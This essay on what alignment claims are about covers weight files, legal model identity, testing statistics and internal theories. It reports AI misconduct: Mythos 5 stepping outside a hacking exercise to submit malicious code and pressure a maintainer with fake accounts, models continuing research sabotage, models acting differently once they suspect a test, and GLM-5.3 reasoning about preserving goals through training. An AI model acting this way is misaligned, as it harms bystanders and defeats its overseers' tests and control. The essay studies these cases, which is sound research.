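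Risk assessments also often set aside the safeguards around a model. Anthropic judged that "unsafeguarded" Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat models with "systemic risk" similarly, a category that carries extra duties for the most capable models. A developer cannot remove a model from that category by citing its safeguards, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk that the safeguards reduce.

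### What supervenience leaves open

The supervenience argument is valid, but it applies equally well to the electric charges in a memory chip. Two identical machines cannot hold different weights without holding different charges, so the charges also determine the model's probabilities, yet nobody concludes that alignment claims should be about charges. The weights and the file's creation date together also determine the probabilities, because adding an irrelevant fact to a sufficient set of facts leaves it sufficient.

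Raw weights are also a poor vocabulary for claims about alignment. A list of every set of weights that produces refusals would be as unwieldy as Fodor's list of everything that can serve as money, and it would not help a researcher predict what the next model will do.

A defender of the weights can accept all this by distinguishing what a claim is about from the vocabulary it uses, as with the fragile glass. "This file produces refusals when someone runs it" is a claim about a set of weights, stated in the vocabulary of behavior. This reply seems right to me, but accepting it means giving up the idea that an alignment claim describes the numbers in the file.

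### Six files, one function

The order of a network's units is a problem for the view, even as a claim about which thing is aligned. A file has to list a layer's units in some order, but that order does not affect the network's output. Suppose a network has one input x and three hidden units, A, B and C. Each unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network multiplies each unit's value by its outgoing weight and adds the products. The incoming and outgoing weights are 1 and 3 for A, 2 and 1 for B, and −1 and 2 for C.

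For x = 2, the units have the values 2, 4 and 0, so the output is 2·3 + 4·1 + 0·2 = 10. Three units can stand in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders:

| Order of units | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 2, −1 | 3, 1, 2 | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 |
| A, C, B | 1, −1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 + 0 + 4 = 10 |
| B, A, C | 2, 1, −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 |
| B, C, A | 2, −1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 + 0 + 6 = 10 |
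| C, A, B | −1, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0 + 6 + 4 = 10 |
| C, B, A | −1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 |

The outputs agree for every other x too, because each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, so each order adds the same three products. If someone swapped the incoming weights of A and B but not their outgoing weights, the output for x = 2 would be 4·3 + 2·1 + 0·2 = 14.

The hidden units in a layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For 4,096 units, a realistic size for a language model, n! is greater than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰. L such layers give (n!)ᴸ files, which all compute the same function in exact arithmetic. On real chips the results can differ slightly, because the order of addition affects rounding.

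These files have different hashes, and most of their numbers are in different places. But a thief who stole a model and shuffled its hidden units would still have the stolen model, and a safety test of the original would still apply to the shuffled copy, apart from the effects of rounding. So alignment can't belong to the exact list of numbers, because each file would then need its own alignment claim.

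The natural repair is to count two files as the same model whenever reordering the units in one produces the other, since unit order doesn't affect the job the model does. This rule also has some basis in how models train. Reordered copies respond alike to the same training, again apart from rounding, because each unit's adjustments depend on its own weights and not on its position. The copies with u = 1 and u = 2 responded differently, so the defender can still treat them as different models.

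A defender who takes this view still refers to the weights, but now groups weight files by what the networks do, both today and after more training, rather than by the numbers in the files.

### Weights need a runtime

Weights stored on a disk can't produce a refusal until a machine runs them on some text. Experiments have also shown that the same released weights can behave differently at lower numerical precision or inside a different scaffold. California's legislators seem to have allowed for this, since SB 53 defines a model weight as a number that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

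The usual reply is to specify standard conditions. "Water boils at 100 °C" is also incomplete, because the boiling point depends on air pressure, so chemists name a standard pressure. A claim that a model's weights are honest can likewise name a standard runtime, along with the other conditions that any claim about a disposition should state. OpenAI states such a condition when it warns that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Similarly, a developer who wants the EU's exemptions for open-source models has to publish more than weights, and the European Commission expects the architecture and information about the infrastructure, tools and settings that the model needs.

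Relativizing the claim makes it precise, but the comparison with water makes it seem more informative than it is. Chemists know how the boiling point changes with pressure, so they can calculate from the standard figure that water boils at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest. No one has a formula for how a refusal rate changes with the runtime, so a result under standard conditions is weak evidence about other conditions until someone tests those too.

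The reply also works best for models with private weights, where it is least needed. A company that keeps its weights private can make sure that they run only in the standard way. Once it publishes them, anyone can choose another runtime, write a new system prompt or train the model further. A claim about published weights has to cover a range of conditions to be of much use to the public, and the developer cannot list them all in advance.

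### What developers test

A product name may not identify a single set of weights. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those products, explains that the two are the same model, except that Fable adds classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an earlier product, Claude Fable 5, could hand flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its name covered two sets of weights.

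Developers also test at more than one level. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On the claude.ai website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. These results are compatible. Visitors to the website need the result from the website, but someone who wants to know how a downloaded or stolen copy of the model would act needs the standard test results.

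Developers have a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities without the safeguards around it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI measured the model's highest hacking scores without the safeguards of the released product, so customers cannot get the version that achieved them. Those scores indicate what someone who stole the model could obtain, but they would be misleading as a description of the product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates safety measures applied to a model from those applied to the system around it.

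A safety report could remove most of the ambiguity by giving a hash of each snapshot (a copy of the weights from one moment in training) that the developer tested, along with the runtime, system prompt and classifiers in use. An outside auditor with access to both files could then use the hashes to check whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested.

### When a changed model is legally a new one

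Lawmakers have had to decide how much a model can change before it counts as another model. The EU AI Act mentions fine-tuning "into new models" without saying when this happens. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission reads the word "model" broadly, because distillation, quantization and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on a great deal of data, and includes everything the original provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

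Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that a provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model. Under the Commission's rule, a company could change every weight and still have the model it started with. The rule depends on where the weights came from and who changed them, not on their numerical values or whether the model still behaves as it did.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These are mostly facts about behavior. Because they are hard to measure, the Commission offers an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which the modification must exceed. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with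 systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

This threshold is high. Training a model with P weights on D tokens takes about 6PD operations. If the later training adjusts all the weights, P stays the same, so the new data must contain more than D/3 tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.54 billion weights trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.66 × 10²³ operations. Another company would have to train it on more than 6 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Ten thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each contain 10 million tokens, or 1/600,000 of that amount.

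The Commission acknowledges that few companies will reach that figure. Computing power is a weak proxy for changes in alignment, because training on a small dataset can undo a model's safety training. The Commission's underlying test would be better, although it does not list honesty or willingness to refuse. A model that became less honest without becoming more capable would count as new only if the change affected its systemic risk.

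The weights do matter when it is unclear who modified a model. A customer may fine-tune a model through a company's online service without having a copy of the weights. The Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the company had modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2, 2026 it has had the power to fine providers, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office relied mainly on talks with companies before then.

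The American rules rely on training history as well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, its model becomes a frontier model partway through the second stage. The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so the law doesn't specify the level of description for that decision.

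SB 53 also refers to weights in its rule on theft and to conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers acts such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definitions and will take effect on January 1, 2027.

The original version of New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covered distillation. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a smaller model with similar capabilities could count as a frontier model if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's outputs and spent more than $5 million on computing. Under that clause, a model's status depended on both its lineage and its behavior, so the law could cover capabilities transferred to a different set of weights. An amendment in March 2026 removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York's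 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Now, as in California, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

| Change | EU, by the original provider | EU, by another company | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization without more training | Same model | Same model by the computing threshold | New report only if the developer considers the change substantial |
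| Fine-tuning | Same model | New model above a third of the original computing power | Adds to the operations counted; new report if the change is substantial |
| Distillation | Apparently the same model | Probably a separate model; the teacher's training does not count toward its total | No specific rule; the student's own training counts |

None of these rules identifies a model with an exact set of weights. That would be impractical, since every training step would create a new model with new paperwork. A defender of weight-level claims can fairly reply that the rules exist to assign duties to companies, and that those duties may continue through changes that make old test results unreliable. If a provider quantizes its own model, EU officials will treat the result as the same model, but its refusal rate may have changed, so someone has to measure it again. The Commission's approach allows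 for this by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing the risks of the "same" model for as long as it is in use.

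## The case that alignment belongs to behavior

According to the behavioral view, alignment claims are only about what a model does and would do. A model is honest, for example, if it tells the truth and would also do so on inputs it has not yet received. Someone who measures a refusal rate again after quantizing a model wants to know how the model now behaves, regardless of how its weights have changed.

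The simplest argument for the view is that AI systems help or harm people through what they do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that one of its hacking exercises had gone wrong. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI treated this as a failure of alignment. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended",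 including whether it respects its limits.

Testers can also measure behavior without a theory of machine minds. They can count how often a model submits malicious code without first deciding whether it has beliefs, and they can run the same test on systems whose internal workings differ or are hidden. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants in an AI laboratory, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage by any of the four. They could read the full reasoning text of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less material to check the GPT-5 result against, but that result means the same as the others.

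### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this way of thinking its best-known defense. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier essays, he describes three ways to predict what a thing will do:

- From the physical stance, we use its material makeup and the laws of physics.
- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
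- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

A person playing against a chess computer can predict that it will move a threatened queen by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat, even if the person knows nothing about its circuits or program. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behavior across many situations, the system really has beliefs and desires. On this view, a computer built from different materials could easily have the same beliefs and desires, because the player would make the same prediction about it.

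This may seem too generous, since we could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still will achieve this. Dennett answers that this description adds nothing to what we could already predict from the lectern's weight and the floor under it. With the chess computer, however, the intentional stance is usually the only practical way to predict the next move.

If we take this stance toward a language model, "this model wants to please its users" becomes a hypothesis we can test. If it is true, the model should agree with a user who claims that a sum comes to 12, and just as readily with another who claims that it comes to 14. If the model corrects both users, we have evidence against the hypothesis, whatever the model's architecture.

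The stance works less well when a model's words and actions disagree. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the exercise after the hacking incident. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. No single set of beliefs and desires neatly fits its reasoning, its answers and its attacks. The researchers could still count the attacks, and they found similar results in models from other companies.

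### Goals defined by conduct

Some alignment researchers define goals in Dennett's spirit. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied systems that do well in training and then skillfully pursue the wrong goal in a new setting, even though their designers had rewarded the right behavior. Their definition has three parts:

- A model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, for example with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.
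- Its behavior is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, we can view that behavior as performing the corresponding task well.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior there is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to have a desire to pursue it.

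One of their examples is an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a simulated world, in an order it did not know. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent competently followed the new bot, steering around obstacles as well as before, while its score fell further and further below zero. This was a failure of goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a failure of capability.

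Another agent earned points by collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The researchers found the problem and a remedy without looking inside the agent.

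The definition is less purely behavioral than it looks. Whether a model is capable of a task depends on how it would respond to tuning, and two networks that now compute the same function can respond differently to the same training. A behavioral description may also leave developers unsure what to fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise defines goal misgeneralization by behavior, but it also introduces a separate notion of internally represented goals. It considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of actions and one that scores the results. Better predictions would normally make this agent more competent, but if the scoring part is biased, they could lead to worse outcomes because the agent would plan more effectively toward the wrong goal.

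### Observed behavior and dispositions

"The model refused all 3,000 requests" reports observed behavior, and it remains true whatever the model does tomorrow. "The model refuses requests of this kind" ascribes a behavioral disposition, and a customer or regulator can only learn what to expect from this second kind of claim. The same observed behavior can fit more than one disposition. In short episodes, the shield-collecting agent's behavior fitted both "collects shields when there are monsters" and "collects shields all the time", and only longer episodes could show which was closer to the truth.

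A later round of sabotage tests had a similar result. UK AISI found no case in which a model began to sabotage research unprompted. But when the institute tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 never. "Does not sabotage research" would have been a fair summary of the first set of results, but it is false as a general claim about three of these models. Such a claim needs to include the conditions under which it holds, which can be details as small as the format of a question.

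Defenders of the behavioral view therefore need some reason to believe that untested behavior will resemble tested behavior.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even a perfect disposition to behave intelligently would not make a system intelligent. He imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that message and prints the next one. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three messages so far and prints the fourth.

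The machine would do as well as a person in any hour-long test, even though it only looks up its replies. Block concludes that it is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. The same may be true of alignment. If the programmers listed only conversations in which the replies are honest and kind, the machine would behave admirably without caring about honesty or about anybody.

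A common reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The machine would need replies for 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it gives sensible replies across a huge range of new conversations, it must produce them by a method that needs less storage than a lookup table.

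Block anticipated this reply. He was attacking a theory of what intelligence is, so he only needed the machine to be possible in principle. The machine's size matters more to a tester, who wants to know what good behavior indicates about systems that exist. Real models may have memorized the answers to published test questions, a small-scale version of Block's trick. Testers can check for this by writing new questions.

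A better reply separates claims about conduct from claims about motives. "This system does not help with serious crimes" would be true of Block's machine if its list contained no such help, and its users would be just as safe as with a system that understood why crime is wrong. "This system wants to be honest" is a claim about motives. Anyone who fully accepts Dennett's view seems forced to say that the machine has wants, which is hard to believe of a list. Block's example is therefore a problem for behavioral accounts of motives, but not for claims about conduct.

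### Endless rules and 3,000 tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan doubts that tests can support even claims about a model's behavior. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. A model following either rule would give the same answers in every test before that moment. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one, and there are indefinitely many such rules. Arvan concludes that no amount of testing can reliably show that a model is aligned.

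Arvan's premise is correct, and it applies to everything we learn from experience. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far is both green and "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Nobody expects emeralds to look blue after that date, because we have good reasons to think some rules are more likely than others. Arvan's argument rules out certainty about how a model will behave, but engineers can't be certain how a bridge will behave either.

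Arvan can answer that a model, unlike an emerald, might have a reason to behave well only until it had more power, if it plans ahead and has goals its developers would reject. A rule that predicts good behavior until a certain date would then be less arbitrary than "grue". How worried we should be depends on how likely training is to produce such a model, and tests of conduct alone may not settle that. But Arvan thinks research into a model's internals faces the same problem, since it too examines a small sample of situations, so his argument gives no advantage to the rival views. He recommends rewarding good conduct and deterring bad conduct, as societies do with people.

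Statistics can make the limits of testing more exact. Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of requests, and a tester draws n requests at random from those it will meet in use. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence, we set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model that fails about 0.1 percent of the time would still pass 3,000 tests in a row about one time in twenty. So passing all 3,000 tests is consistent with up to about 1,000 failures in every million requests.

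| Tests, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester writes 50 requests and words each of them in 60 ways, for a total of 3,000 tests. If the wording doesn't affect the model's behavior, the tester learns no more than they would from 50 tests, and the limit is 5.8 percent.

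A failure rate measured in testing holds only for inputs like those tested. Suppose a model fails on 0.01 percent of ordinary questions and 2 percent of long, unsupervised tasks. If long tasks make up 1 percent of the tests, the overall failure rate in testing will be about 0.03 percent. If they make up 20 percent of real use, the failure rate there will be about 0.41 percent, almost fourteen times as high. Running more tests with the same mixture would measure the testing rate more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to the rate in real use.

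Arvan's worry is most serious for rare triggers. If a model always fails on a type of request that makes up one in 100,000 of those it receives, 3,000 random tests have only about a 3 percent chance of including one. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would receive about 100 of them. Testers can look for such requests on purpose, but then the formula does not apply, because it assumes random sampling.

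Bad results can be informative with far fewer tests. The 9 failures in 43 runs of the hacking exercise are enough to refute the claim "Mythos 5 stays within its limits". If the 43 runs are treated as a random sample, the failure rate in that exercise is probably between about 11 and 35 percent.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this arithmetic relies on a model treating a request in a test as it would treat the same request from a customer, but current models often notice that they may be in a test.

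How often models notice that they are being tested depends heavily on the test and on what counts as awareness. Souly and colleagues found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a measure on which the same model scored nearly 80 percent.

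A model can also notice a test without changing its behavior, so the effect on behavior has to be measured separately. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and, in some runs, began the prompt with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. That sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

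Anthropic has looked inside the model for the effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. We can't assume they became better. OpenAI describes how a model may recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, when the intended behavior is to refuse a dangerous instruction.

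A defender of the behavioral view can reply that sensitivity to tests is a behavioral disposition. Peralice measured it by changing one sentence in the prompt and counting how often the model cheated. A behavioral claim can include such conditions, as in "Fable 5.2 cheats on this task in 34 percent of runs, or 7 percent if the prompt mentions a benchmark." Developers can also aim for what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

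The reply depends on how well testers can reproduce the conditions of real use. Souly and colleagues compared records of real programming work with simulated versions of the same kind of work and asked models to pick out the simulation. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But all of them found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work, partly because a model would rarely meet such high-stakes situations in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues point out that if a task looks equally suspicious in real use, the model will suspect a test there too, so the test result may still apply.

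For now, good behavior is harder to interpret than bad behavior because it can have two explanations. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers examined them after the hacking incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

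Developers can also monitor what a model does in use instead of relying on tests alone. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this oversight is increasingly important because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended. But the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

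### The desired answer for another reason

A model may also give the desired answer in every test for a reason its developers didn't intend. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. A customer can't tell from the bill whether the shopkeeper cares about fairness.

Researchers at the safety organization Apollo Research found unexpected reasons of this kind while reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models, even though the tasks did not mention training or future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding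 what to do. In these examples GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals that developers do not want.

Behaviorists can say that a difference in reasons matters only if it would sometimes change conduct. The calculating shopkeeper would overcharge if it ever became good for business, which is a fact about the shopkeeper's dispositions. A difference that could never affect conduct would never harm a customer. This seems to explain correctly why reasons matter, but it doesn't help testers much in finding the circumstances where conduct would change. Højmark and Newman found their lead in the text of the model's reasoning. That text is also an output, and Mythos 5's invalid justifications show that testers can't simply trust it.

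Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, from the model's attempts to work out what would earn a reward. They recommend studying it throughout training, because by the time the finished model is tested, the reasoning may already have changed the model's goals.

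## The case that alignment belongs to functional organization

If a model can behave well for reasons its developers never intended, it is natural to define alignment by what goes on inside it. On the functional view, a system is aligned when its internal states play the right roles, regardless of which numbers implement them. An honest model, for example, might have an internal state that tracks what is true and controls what the model tells its users.

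The view handles several earlier cases well. The six files with reordered units have the same functional organization, so one claim about alignment covers all six. Block's conversation machine lacks the right organization, however kind its replies are, because nothing in it tracks truth or harm. The Clock and the Pizza count as different even though they compute the same sums.

People who hold this view disagree about which internal states matter. Some look for an objective, some for an intention, and some for the traits of a character that the network presents.

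### An objective inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior.

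Training is itself a search, through possible weights, and it may produce a network that also searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after the Greek for "below", and distinguish three objectives:

- The base objective is the one that training uses to score the network.
- The mesa-objective is the one that the network's own search uses.
- The behavioral objective is the one that the network's behavior appears to serve.

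Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It might learn the objective "reach a door" or "reach something red", and its behavior in training would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would skillfully go to the wrong objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. A robustly aligned agent has a learned objective (the mesa-objective) that also agrees with the training objective (the base objective) in new settings.

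The behavioral definition of goal misgeneralization applies only once the doors turn blue and the agent behaves wrongly. On the internal definition, the two agents already differ during training, so a researcher who could read their objectives could tell them apart before the failure.

The definition applies only to networks that search. Other networks have no mesa-objective, though they still have a trivial behavioral objective, as even a bottle cap does. Hubinger and colleagues also think it is unclear whether a system must search to pursue a coherent objective, or whether searching is enough. This makes the account hard to apply to a language model, which may pursue goals in conversation without scoring plans in any one place.

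### Trying to do what the operator wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a less demanding definition. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he writes that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition is about motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Learning more about H would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Likewise, an aligned AI can fail to foresee a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake.

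Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "motive" means for an AI system. He rejects the simple answer that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person who decides not to have children is not failing at something they were trying to do.

The definition doesn't mention internal states, so someone who agrees with Dennett could accept it and attribute motives to the system based on its behavior. The definition becomes a functional claim if "trying" requires an internal state that represents what the operator wants and guides the choice of actions.

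### A character the network presents

The third version places the relevant traits in a persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, begins with pre-training. To predict how a story continues, a network has to model what its characters want. The researchers gave a story to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been through pre-training. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The network continued the story with David giving a lukewarm reference.

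After pre-training, developers train the network on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. On the persona selection model, this post-training mostly changes which version of the Assistant the network presents. Each training example is evidence about the character. If a reply y to an input x is more likely from one kind of character than from another, training on it makes the first kind more probable:

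P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona).

Suppose a network gives 90 percent probability to an honest Assistant and 10 percent to a dishonest one. A developer who wants to keep the system prompt secret trains the network to answer that it has no system prompt. If the honest character would give this false answer 1 percent of the time and the dishonest one 50 percent of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the dishonest character to

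(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85 percent.

If the developer instead trains the network to say that it can't share the prompt, and both characters would say so equally often, the probability stays at 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and training follows Bayes' rule only loosely at best, but Marks and colleagues predict the same direction of change. They advise developers to prefer the truthful refusal.

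Some evidence for this account comes from language models' internal activations. Researchers have found activation patterns that appear when a model processes text about secretive or flattering people, and strengthening those patterns makes the Assistant secretive or flattering too. Other researchers found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. So the states used to model fictional people appear to play a similar role in producing the Assistant.

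Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. An intermediate view is that the network may have a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

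They give an example of why such a switch would matter. Suppose a network can present Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to present an Alice who lies, or to present Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, users get a misleading answer although neither character is dishonest. A researcher who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

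A coin-toss experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that is not in its voice. Marks and colleagues wrote an unfinished user message in which the user would ask for help with a math problem about dice if a coin landed heads, and for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many such messages, the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may affect other text. Marks and colleagues do not think the result strongly favors either explanation.

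### What each version predicts when the weights change

Suppose a hospital compresses a model to save money, and the smaller version starts recommending wrong drug doses. A behavioral test would show that the model has become less reliable. The functional versions also require a judgment about why. The predictions in the first two rows below are inferences from the definitions, and those in the third row extend Marks and colleagues' claims about training to other changes.

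| Version | Alignment survives if | Alignment has changed if |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objective | The network's search still uses the same objective, even if it searches less well | The search uses another objective, even if behavior so far looks the same |
| Intent | The system still tries to do what its operator wants, even if it makes more mistakes | It tries to do something else, even if it has become more accurate |
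| Persona | The network still presents a character with the same traits, even if it does so clumsily | A character with different traits becomes more likely |

All three versions allow a model to become worse at its job without becoming less aligned. The pattern of errors can help distinguish a loss of capability from a loss of alignment. If the wrong doses are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the compression has probably damaged the model's arithmetic or memory. If the errors all increase sales of one company's drug, lost precision alone doesn't explain them.

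The persona selection model also predicts that traits will change together when they tend to go together in people. A network trained to lie about its system prompt should also become more willing to lie about other things. But the theory attributes some strange errors to failures of the network, not to traits of the character. Marks and colleagues compare an assistant that says 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to a character in a story who gets a fact wrong because the author did not know better.

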